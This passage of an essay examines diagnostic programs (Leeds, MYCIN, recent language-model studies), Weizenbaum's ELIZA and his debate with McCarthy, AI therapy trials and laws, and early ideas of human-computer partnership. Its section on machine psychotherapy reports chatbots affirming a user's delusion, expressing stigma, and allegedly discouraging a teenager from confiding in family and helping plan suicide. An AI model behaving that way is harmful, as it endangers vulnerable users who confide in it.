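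The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities using evidence, to choose among seven diagnoses. In the trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain without an apparent cause. Suppose that a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with unexplained pain. For a patient with this symptom, the score for appendicitis is 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.168 and the score for unexplained pain is 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.098, so appendicitis is now the more likely of the two. The program combined many symptoms in this way. It needed records of earlier patients to supply the figures, and Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, describe a version that drew on 600 of them.

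The program was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, the registrars in 77.0% and the junior house surgeons in 72.2%. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. If the surgeons had followed it, they would have operated needlessly on six patients with unexplained pain. They actually did so about twenty times, and also waited more than eight hours before operating on six patients who did have appendicitis.

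This was a fairer test than most because the researchers included nearly every patient who arrived with the complaint. The senior doctors had an advantage, since they often saw patients hours later, when the signs were clearer. But the program relied on a doctor to press on the abdomen and decide what he felt, so the trial compared two ways of using a doctor's findings. It also took place in a single hospital.

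The doctors improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendixes that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards the old level after the trial ended in August 1972. They suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of recording findings for a computer. Some of the doctors' mistakes may therefore have come from working habits, which a hospital could change without letting a program make the diagnosis.

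### Ten cases of meningitis

The Leeds program relied on statistics, whereas MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, was a symbolic AI program. It applied several hundred if-then rules, drawn largely from specialists' experience, to recommend drugs for serious infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on meningitis, which doctors often have to treat before they know which organism is responsible.

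A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult and varied cases from hospital records. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

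The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists, 57.5% for the treatments the patients actually received, and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism that turned out to be present, but so did three of the five specialists and the doctors who had treated the patients. The best specialist scored 62.5%, two judgements out of eighty behind MYCIN, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN equalled the specialists than that it surpassed them.

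The trial used only ten cases, and the judges often disagreed. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight judges recommended penicillin alone. The other four judges wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. The trial also left out the examination of the patient, and it measured specialists' approval, not whether patients would recover more often.

### Why hospitals did not take them up

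Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described MYCIN as a research system that needed further evaluation before routine use, which it never reached. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and what its legal status would be. Another practical obstacle was that MYCIN ran on a research computer with no connection to hospital records, so a doctor had to type in answers to a long series of questions, which could take half an hour.

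The Leeds program got further. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a trial of it as an aid to more than 250 doctors in eight centres, with 16,737 patients. But it dealt with only one complaint, and someone had to fill in a form for every patient. The Leeds researchers had already found that doctors were reluctant to use computers.

People also judged a formula's mistakes more harshly than their own. Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others. Its correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 clinicians. Dawes saw one hospital try the formula and then drop it because it made "obvious errors". A mistake that no clinician would make is easy to notice, but the hospital needed to know which method made fewer mistakes overall. Even knowing that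 would not settle who ought to decide, as Weizenbaum argued about psychotherapy.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the clinicians' best objection to formulas. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, so the clinician should overrule it. The biographical article *Paul E. Meehl* reports his answer that mental health professionals rarely have such clear facts. Most of what they notice about a patient is harder to establish than a broken leg and less closely tied to the outcome.

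In a yes-or-no prediction, overruling a formula improves accuracy only if the formula would be wrong in more than half of the cases where the clinician overrules it. If the formula is right 80% of the time overall, he must find a group of cases in which it is right less than half the time. A broken leg easily identifies such cases, but a feeling that a patient is unusually determined may not.

The Leeds trial included eight real cases of this kind. These patients had conditions outside the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so it could not diagnose them. The senior doctors were free to name any disease, but they got only one of the eight right. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but they do show that doctors who are free to notice an exception can still miss it. A program can even have the advantage when its rules already cover the rare case. In the MYCIN trial, prescribers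 failed to cover a treatable organism seven times, five of them in a single case of tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN did not miss it, partly because its rules took account of the patient's week of headaches before admission.

By 2000, William Grove and his colleagues had gathered 136 comparisons of clinicians with formulas and other mechanical methods. In *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock quotes a preface in which Meehl says no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician. Grove's own summary was less one-sided, with mechanical methods clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians clearly better in 6% to 16%. On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. In many of the other studies the two did about equally well, which still favours the formula when it is cheaper.

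These studies are weaker evidence against the broken-leg objection than they seem. Goldberg's clinicians saw only the eleven scores, so they had no chance to notice anything the formula lacked. The objection still justifies letting someone set a formula aside when a plain fact makes it irrelevant, but it doesn't justify a general practice of clinicians adjusting formulas by intuition. Dawes added that exceptions raise a problem of fairness, because a university that admits a student with a low score for some special talent turns away someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked into.

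Other objections have fared worse. The psychologist Robert Holt suggested that a clinician's real work may be understanding people, and prediction only a small part of it. Dawes replied that someone who understands a person should be able to predict at least something about him. A university vice-president told Dawes that his judges were poor. But only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and critics had twenty-five years to produce better judges.

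### Language models and physicians

A formula can use only cues chosen in advance. A large language model can read a patient's whole record, including facts nobody planned for, so the broken-leg objection needs a new test. The reason for Goldberg's result also doesn't carry over to language models, because they may give different answers to the same question.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared a model from OpenAI with physicians on written cases and on randomly selected emergency patients in Boston. *Science* published the study in April 2026. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that, for 76 real patients, the model was right 67% of the time and the doctors 50% to 55% when working from the first notes and measurements. With more information, the model reached 82% and the doctors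 70% to 79%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) adds that the 67% includes diagnoses that were only close to correct.

The early lead, 67% to 55%, amounts to about nine patients and is fairly substantial. The later lead over the better doctor, 82% to 79%, amounts to two or three patients and could easily be chance. The model, o1, dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

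KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who was getting worse. The doctors suspected that the medicine wasn't working. The model correctly pointed to something they had missed, the patient's history of lupus, a disease that can inflame the heart.

But someone had already written down that the patient had lupus, and the model worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside can also see how ill a patient looks and hear how he breathes. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The study did not test whether patients would have fared better if doctors had acted on the model's answers, and the researchers called for trials to find out.

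A larger gap appeared in October 2026, when *Science* published a test of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which makes one language model play five doctors with different jobs. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, another picks tests, a third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), reports that the system diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could look things up diagnosed about 36%.

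One of the patients kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. An ordinary model, GPT-5, concentrated on the nerves and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. Picking out the lack of fruit from a long history looks very much like what Dreyfus called zeroing in.

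International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the physicians were generalists and that the test was a simulation. A generalist would normally send many of these patients to a specialist. The journal had already published the cases, so some may have been in the model's training data. It publishes cases because they are unusual, whereas almost half the patients in Leeds had nothing that the surgeons could find. A system that is good at recognising scurvy in a set of unusual cases might also suggest rare diseases for people who only have a stomach ache, and a test made up entirely of unusual cases cannot measure how often it would do so.

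## Which decisions should be left to people

The trials of formulas and diagnostic programs tested whether they made fewer mistakes than people. Weizenbaum thought that some decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, should stay with people even if a computer would make fewer mistakes. Buchanan's (1976) *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* describes the book as one about "the immorality of applying computers" to work that only people ought to do. Both men had a stake in the matter, Buchanan because he had helped to build MYCIN, and Weizenbaum because his book grew partly out of people's reactions to his own program.

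### What ELIZA did and how people took it

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version, DOCTOR, played a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, mostly reflecting the patient's words back. Angus (1979) explains in *Wisdom and Machines* that this role meant Weizenbaum didn't have to give the program any knowledge of the world, because the patient would supply it. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats.

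The program looked for keywords in whatever the user typed and picked the one that Weizenbaum had ranked highest. Each keyword had patterns for taking a sentence apart and templates for building a reply. In an example from his 1966 paper, the user types "It seems that you hate me". This fits the pattern

(any words) YOU (any words) ME

so the program splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template for the reply is "What makes you think I ... you", and the third piece goes in the gap, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat "It seems that you alphabetise me" in exactly the same way. When it found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

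*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that the author of such a program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". He proposed to measure success by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on. He expected an explanation of the program to end the illusion, but it often didn't. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

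The psychiatrists surprised Weizenbaum more than the users did. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *more from point of inflection* (2021), he recalled that some of them believed DOCTOR could grow into "a nearly completely automatic form of psychotherapy". Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had written a similar program, suggested with two colleagues in 1966 that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had assumed that therapists help by sharing in a patient's experience and coming to understand it. He wondered how psychiatrists who thought ELIZA's method was a start on that work saw their own job.

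### An intelligence alien to some human concerns

Weizenbaum did not answer the psychiatrists by arguing that computers would stay stupid. In the book he wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. His argument, which Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, restated briefly, was about how an intelligence gets its knowledge. In outline it runs as follows:

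1. People acquire much of their understanding by living as human beings, with a body, a childhood and other people around them.
2. A computer may also learn from experience, but its experience must be different.
3. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to a certain range of human concerns.
4. Some decisions demand wisdom about those concerns.
5. People ought not to give such decisions to computers.

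One of Weizenbaum's examples was the sentence "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" He thought a program might well represent its literal meaning, but he found it hard to see how one could understand it as expressing a shy young man's longing for love. Another of his examples was an American judge who, however clever and fair, could not sit in a Japanese family court because his intelligence is alien to the problems that arise there. Weizenbaum quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in a 1923 case from Puerto Rico that someone brought up within a legal system knows it through "a thousand influences gained only from life".

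Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding from choosing. A computer can decide, in that it can work out what follows from the rules and aims somebody gave it. Choosing includes settling what to aim at and what should count, which takes judgement. He borrowed part of the contrast from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote of the officials behind American policy in Vietnam that they "did not judge; they calculated".

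*Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (Mowshowitz, 1977) has an example that illustrates the distinction, though Mowshowitz did not write it for that purpose. A company considers merging several scattered factories into one. A computer can compare the costs of the new plant, packaging and distribution, and identify the cheaper arrangement. But the extra lorries use fuel, the packaging becomes rubbish, and a single large plant needs more protection against disruption. The company pays for only some of this, and society pays for the rest. Somebody has to decide whether to count society's share, and Mowshowitz feared that nobody would notice this decision once it looked like a technical calculation.

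Angus complained that Weizenbaum explained calculation thoroughly but left judgement undefined, except as something other than calculation. The complaint is fair, and without a definition it is hard to tell the two apart in practice. A judge who reads a sentence off a fixed table is calculating. Goldberg's psychologists thought they were exercising judgement, but weighted sums of eleven scores did slightly better than they did. Not every decision in a job necessarily involves judgement, even if the job's title sounds human.

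### The exchange with McCarthy

Weizenbaum's book attacked by name John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford and had helped formulate the frame problem. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "Nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself a "monstrous obscenity".

McCarthy circulated a hostile review in the spring of 1976, with a list of what he took to be the book's main points. Weizenbaum went through the list on 16 April:

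| The point as McCarthy put it | Weizenbaum's answer |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people | He had set no limit on a computer's reasoning, and had said only that its intelligence would be alien to some human concerns |
| There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do | Yes, this was a main point |
| Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and of life | Science, like any system of thought, gives an impoverished view when people treat it as the only legitimate one |
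| Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge | McCarthy did not rely on science to know who his father was |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | Very few people are bad, but some AI researchers held dangerous views that needed discussion. The Department of Defense was on the whole bad |

Weizenbaum added that the list left out the main point, insofar as there was just one, which is that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it.

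McCarthy clearly misread Weizenbaum on the first point. He had also accused him of thinking that researchers should give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years, but Weizenbaum could quote a page of his book saying that present ignorance is no ground for calling something impossible. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) admitted two days later that such quotations existed and blamed the book's inconsistency. He had already complained in an early draft of the review (McCarthy, 1976) of extreme statements "followed later by contradictory assertions". He had some reason to complain, since Weizenbaum wrote in one place that a computer's intelligence would be alien to a great many human concerns, and in another that it would be alien to all authentic ones.

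McCarthy conceded that people know who their parents are through common sense, not science, and retreated to the claim that science is the main reliable source of general knowledge. He then admitted that he was not satisfied with that formulation either.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum did disagree about whether a computer could understand people. McCarthy pointed out that people who are deaf and blind still arrive at a view of the world much like everyone else's. Helen Keller, for instance, learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Her example shows how much a mind can learn from limited sensory information. But Keller also had a body that got hungry and a family that loved her, and those were closer to what Weizenbaum had in mind than sight and hearing were.

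McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about the word "cure". McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He knew of no therapy program he would support, and thought it premature to work on one until people understood the mind better. But he wanted such a program to be tested as doctors test any new therapy, for effectiveness and side effects. He objected strongly to Weizenbaum's habit of calling research "obscene", since people might use the word to stop work before anyone had tested it.

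Benjamin Kuipers, who worked at MIT's AI laboratory, was more sympathetic. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) tried to put the book's good points more calmly than Weizenbaum had. He expected an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. He thought social scientists could say how much culture a client needs to share with a psychiatrist or a judge, and that by this measure a computer would be unsuitable for either role. He called this a technical judgement, not a moral one. He also wanted the public to understand that a human being is responsible for whatever a machine does.

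The geneticist Joshua Lederberg rejected most of Weizenbaum's book, but he found one "persuasive kernel" in it: compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of being human and of "having shared love" (Lederberg, 1976, *Weizenbaum book*). He inferred that people should ask for the same experience in the human beings they trust with moral decisions, a point Weizenbaum had not stressed.

### From "alien" to "ought not"

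Kuipers's version of the argument depends on how good the machine's decisions are. A computer judge that lacks the background to understand the people before it will probably make bad decisions. Likewise, the American should not serve as a judge in the Japanese family court because he would misunderstand the families. If he somehow understood them better than the local judges did, most of the objection would disappear. On this reading, alienness is a reason to expect mistakes, and therefore to test a machine before relying on it.

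Weizenbaum granted that a computer might sometimes get a decision right, but objected that it would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). He didn't explain why a person should refuse a correct decision because of its basis, and for many decisions it would be strange to do so. A patient with stomach pain in Leeds wanted the surgeon to operate if he had appendicitis and not otherwise. The diagnostic program's lack of any experience of pain was no reason to prefer more needless operations.

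People even accept some decisions that involve no understanding. Courts pick jurors by lot, and from 1969 the United States used a lottery to decide which young men to draft for Vietnam. Weizenbaum objected that computers making psychiatric judgements were flipping coins "in much more sophisticated ways", but a coin is sometimes the fairest method available. His own distinction between choosing and deciding shows why. People had chosen the draft lottery and could argue about whether to keep it, and the draw only decided the order in which men were called up.

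His next conclusion was also more cautious than the word "necessarily" suggests. He argued that because we do not "now" know how to make computers wise, we ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This allows for a wise computer in the future, a possibility that the claim about unacceptable bases rules out.

A better argument rests on what people want when they turn to someone. A widow wants a letter of condolence to come from a friend who is sorry, and a better-written letter from a stranger would not replace it. A patient who wants another person to understand him cannot get that from a machine, even one that achieves better results on a symptom questionnaire. The argument holds even if the machine is intelligent. However, it covers only part of psychotherapy, since someone who is afraid of lifts may just want to stop being afraid.

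In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, as he thought many surgeons came to see their patients and finally themselves. On McCarthy's understanding of "cure", this would count as a side effect, and researchers could look for it by asking patients. Weizenbaum also feared that a whole culture would, more slowly, change its idea of what a human being is. A trial of a few hundred patients could not detect that change, and he presented this fear as a belief with which others might disagree.

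Responsibility is another reason to keep a person in charge. Berry quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 remark that once "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it. Someone who loses their liberty or job can reasonably ask another person to explain the decision and answer for it. The argument requires a person who can change the decision and take the blame, though that person may still use a machine's advice. It applies equally to decisions made by a simple formula, so it does not depend on the machine being an alien intelligence.

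So the argument that machines ought not to make decisions because they are alien does not hold for all decisions. If a machine decides better than a person would, its alienness alone is a poor reason to refuse it. Those who want to keep the decision for people need to show that the person affected is entitled to a human decision-maker.

### Whether language models exercise judgement

Language models also give reason to doubt the earlier steps of the argument, because they learn from what people have written about being human, including many descriptions of the childhood they never had. Novels are full of shy young men and dinner invitations, and a current model can easily explain what such an invitation might mean.

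Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes no essential difference. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing it by one's values, and compare each stage with what a language model does instead. A person hears the tension in a voice, sees how close the speaker is standing, has motives and can notice being unsure, while the model receives a string of text and calculates which words are likely to come next. They conclude that the model imitates the results of judgement without going through the process. They use "Epistemia" to mean the condition in which people accept a plausible answer instead of one that somebody has evaluated, and so feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it.

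The warning to users is a good one, and ELIZA's users would have been early examples of people who needed it. The claim about the models is harder to assess. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model with only the transcript might take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, which is a prediction about performance that anyone can test. They grant that models have become better at recognising sarcasm and emotional tone, though they describe the improvement as fragile. They also hold that a larger model only refines its probability estimates and comes no closer to judging. But we can't tell what a system computes along the way just from knowing that it produces its answer one likely word at a time. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied output only a move, but its internal numbers contained information about moves further ahead.

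In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) defends Turing's experimental approach to machine intelligence. Turing proposed testing whether a machine could learn to converse so well that ordinary people would take it for a human being. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from doing the experiment. Gonçalves warns against the AI effect, the habit of saying that a task needs intelligence until a machine does it and then saying that it doesn't. The same could easily happen with "judgement" if nobody specifies beforehand what would count as exercising it.

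Gonçalves thinks ELIZA unfairly damaged the reputation of Turing's test. Turing wanted a machine that had learned, and ruled out one built just to pass. Weizenbaum's program did not learn, and he used it to study how easily people could be misled. This difference also matters for therapy. A conversation that satisfies the user shows that the machine converses well, but the secretary's reaction to ELIZA shows that even a simple program can achieve this. To find out whether a model has good judgement about patients, researchers have to give it situations in which a bad answer would do harm, and compare its answers with those of therapists.

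### Machine psychotherapy since 2025

In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot based on a language model that they had trained further on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

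Among participants with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group. The researchers also reported effect sizes, which express the difference between the groups as a multiple of the usual spread in scores. At four and eight weeks, these were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

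These results are evidence against the view that a machine can't relieve mental suffering. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they are getting a new treatment often improve partly for that reason, and the trial can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. The trial also tested Therabot under clinical supervision. Staff read the conversations, contacted participants 15 times over concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and stepped in 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written.

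Users' ratings of their bond with Therabot are some evidence against Weizenbaum's fear that patients would feel like objects. The ratings don't show that Therabot understood anyone, and the trial was too short to show how its users would come to think of themselves.

Most people who confide in a machine use general chatbots, which companies built for many purposes and no clinician monitors, rather than one like Therabot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure measures how many people bring such troubles to ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them.

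In another study from 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested language models and commercial therapy chatbots with statements a therapist might hear. When a user wrote that he knew he was dead, some of the chatbots went along with it. Reflecting a patient's words back to him, as ELIZA did, is dangerous when he is describing a delusion, even though it is harmless when he is talking about a boat trip. The models also expressed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards people with depression, and newer and larger models were not reliably better.

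The most serious allegations are in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A therapist who behaved as the parents allege would lose his licence, though a lawsuit cannot show how often such things happen.

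In a 1983 review for The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum objected to a book on Japanese computer research for its picture of a robot that would listen to old people's stories and mean it when it asked for more. He called this a machine "programmed to lie". When told that many patients preferred a computer to a doctor, he asked what was wrong with the doctors and suggested putting that right first. That is a sensible question for a health service to ask, but it is less use to a person on a waiting list who would have nobody to talk to tonight without a chatbot.

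### Decisions that the law reserves for people

In August 2025 Illinois enacted a law on therapy, Weizenbaum's main example. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some other support if the client agrees. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 for each violation.

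The act makes no exception for a program that has done well in a trial. Anyone who offered Therabot to the public in Illinois as therapy would probably break the law. A general chatbot that doesn't claim to provide therapy probably isn't covered, and neither are self-help materials. The act may therefore keep out the kind of program that researchers have tested on patients while leaving people free to confide in an untested kind. Legislators who share McCarthy's view would do better to require trials and supervision, as regulators do for medicines. Those who share Weizenbaum's view would have to explain why a program's label matters so much when the conversation may be the same.

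California has taken a different approach to companion chatbots, which Illinois mostly leaves alone. Since January 2026 it has required companies that run them to tell users they are talking to a machine if users might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The disclosure rule at least partly addresses Weizenbaum's complaint about lying. But his secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program, so disclosure would not have changed her understanding of it.

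The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the contract or account of someone who gets jobs through an app, such as a courier or driver. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review. Software may still assign the jobs and set the prices, but the people who oversee it must have the training and authority to overrule it. Member states must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

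This rule applies whether or not the software understands couriers. A program might well be more consistent than a manager in judging which couriers have missed too many deliveries. But the directive gives a courier someone to argue with, who can hear that he missed them because he was in hospital and can give him his job back.

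## What people and computers achieve together

A law that reserves a decision for a person usually still lets a machine advise that person. Whether the advice improves the decision is a question about a human-computer combination, in which a person or group and a computer work on one task and are judged by their joint result. In the 1960s, both supporters and critics of AI expected such combinations to do things that neither partner could do alone. They had almost no measurements to go on, and later experiments have supported this expectation only under certain conditions.

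### Licklider's record of his working day

In the spring and summer of 1957, after finding no study of scientific thinking comparable to the time-and-motion studies of factory work, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) admitted that the main thing he did was keep records. He was more worried that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think.

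For example, he once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making their figures comparable. He then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by whether he could manage the clerical labour.

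Licklider knew that one man was a poor sample. His record also measures only time, not the quality of his ideas. If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, he could have done the same thinking in 15% of the time, but a scientist who plots his own graphs may notice things while plotting them.

Licklider based his division of labour on this record and on a comparison of human and machine abilities. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They would also handle situations so unlikely that nobody had programmed the computer for them. Such situations matter because there are many of them. If each of a hundred possible mishaps independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on a given day, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations,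 draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It would also recognise patterns and pick out relevant facts where it could, but Licklider expected its role in those tasks to be clearly secondary.

In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J.C.R. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it and feeds inside its fruit, neither of which can live without the other. He wanted computers to help with problems that nobody could fully state in advance, and to do so quickly enough to keep up with events. With the computers of 1960, a commander might formulate his problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and receive twenty feet of paper covered in numbers the following week, after the battle had ended. Licklider distinguished the partnership he wanted from tools that merely extended a person's reach, and from the "semi-automatic"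 systems of his day, in which people did whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

Licklider listed what engineers would have to provide first:

- **Time-sharing.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so many people would have to use it at once. He imagined "thinking centers" in 10 or 15 years, connected to one another and to their users by wire.
- **Memory.** Storing the whole technical literature would cost billions of dollars. He proposed to store figures and references, leave the rest in books, and organise the memory so that a user could find an item by name or by pattern.
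- **Language.** People give each other goals, while programmers had to give a computer every step. A traveller from Boston to Los Angeles does not start with a detailed specification of the route.
- **Displays and controls.** Most computers offered little more than an electric typewriter. He wanted a desktop on which the person and the computer could both draw, and speech recognition for about 2,000 words, since nobody could take a general away from his work to teach him to type.

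Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever, and conceded that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His proposal was therefore compatible with everything Simon had predicted except the dates, and it gives no reason to expect that a person will always improve on what a machine can do alone.

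### What each partner does better

Nine years earlier, a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts had asked how to divide the work of air traffic control between people and machines. Their answer included eleven statements, which later engineers called the Fitts list. The list appears in full in a study by de Winter and Dodou (2011), *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, and in shortened form it reads:

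| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
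| Exercising judgement | |

In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. Computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and neural networks recognise many patterns that only people could recognise then.

Jordan, an early critic of the list, accepted in 1963 that its facts were correct but objected to comparing people with machines at all, because he thought their abilities complemented each other. Dekker and Woods went further in 2002 and denied that either partner has fixed strengths. When a machine takes over a job, the people around it develop new strengths and new weaknesses. For instance, a clerk who no longer does the sums may lose the ability to notice an absurd total.

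De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it captures how engineers mostly automate what machines do better, even though it ignores boredom, cost and much else. This is reasonable if the list is meant to describe what engineers do. But the quality of a joint result also depends on how people and machines pass work to each other, which a list of separate abilities leaves out.

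### Engelbart's architect

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, put the handover at the centre. In his report to the Air Force, Engelbart (1962), *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He held that people never meet such problems with their bare abilities. They rely on four kinds of help:

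- artifacts, meaning physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers
- language, including the concepts into which people divide the world
- methodology, or the procedures by which they organise their work
- training in how to use the other three

Douglas Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system, made up of a trained person and the artifacts, language and methods they use. Giving someone a computer changes only the artifacts, and they may need new methods and training before it helps them.

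Engelbart illustrated this with an imaginary architect who designs a building on a three-foot screen with the help of a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect tries out a hillside site, a floor slab and some walls, and the clerk redraws the view each time. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect strong light onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. The clerk also simulates the future occupants' daily movements to find where they will get in each other's way.

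Engelbart recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to achieve the next ones. He proposed starting with computer programming, presumably because better programmers could build better tools for everyone else. He saw no reason why such a programme could not improve people's intellectual effectiveness as much as transport had improved since horses and sailing boats. He had no trial to support this, and he said plainly that the architect in his example was fictional.

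### The critics' version

The critics of AI also supported combining people and computers. Bar-Hillel proposed using human post-editors in machine translation, and the ALPAC committee supported machine aids for translators. Dreyfus wrote that Bar-Hillel, Oettinger and Pierce had each proposed a symbiosis of people and computers, and he recommended one himself at the end of his 1965 paper.

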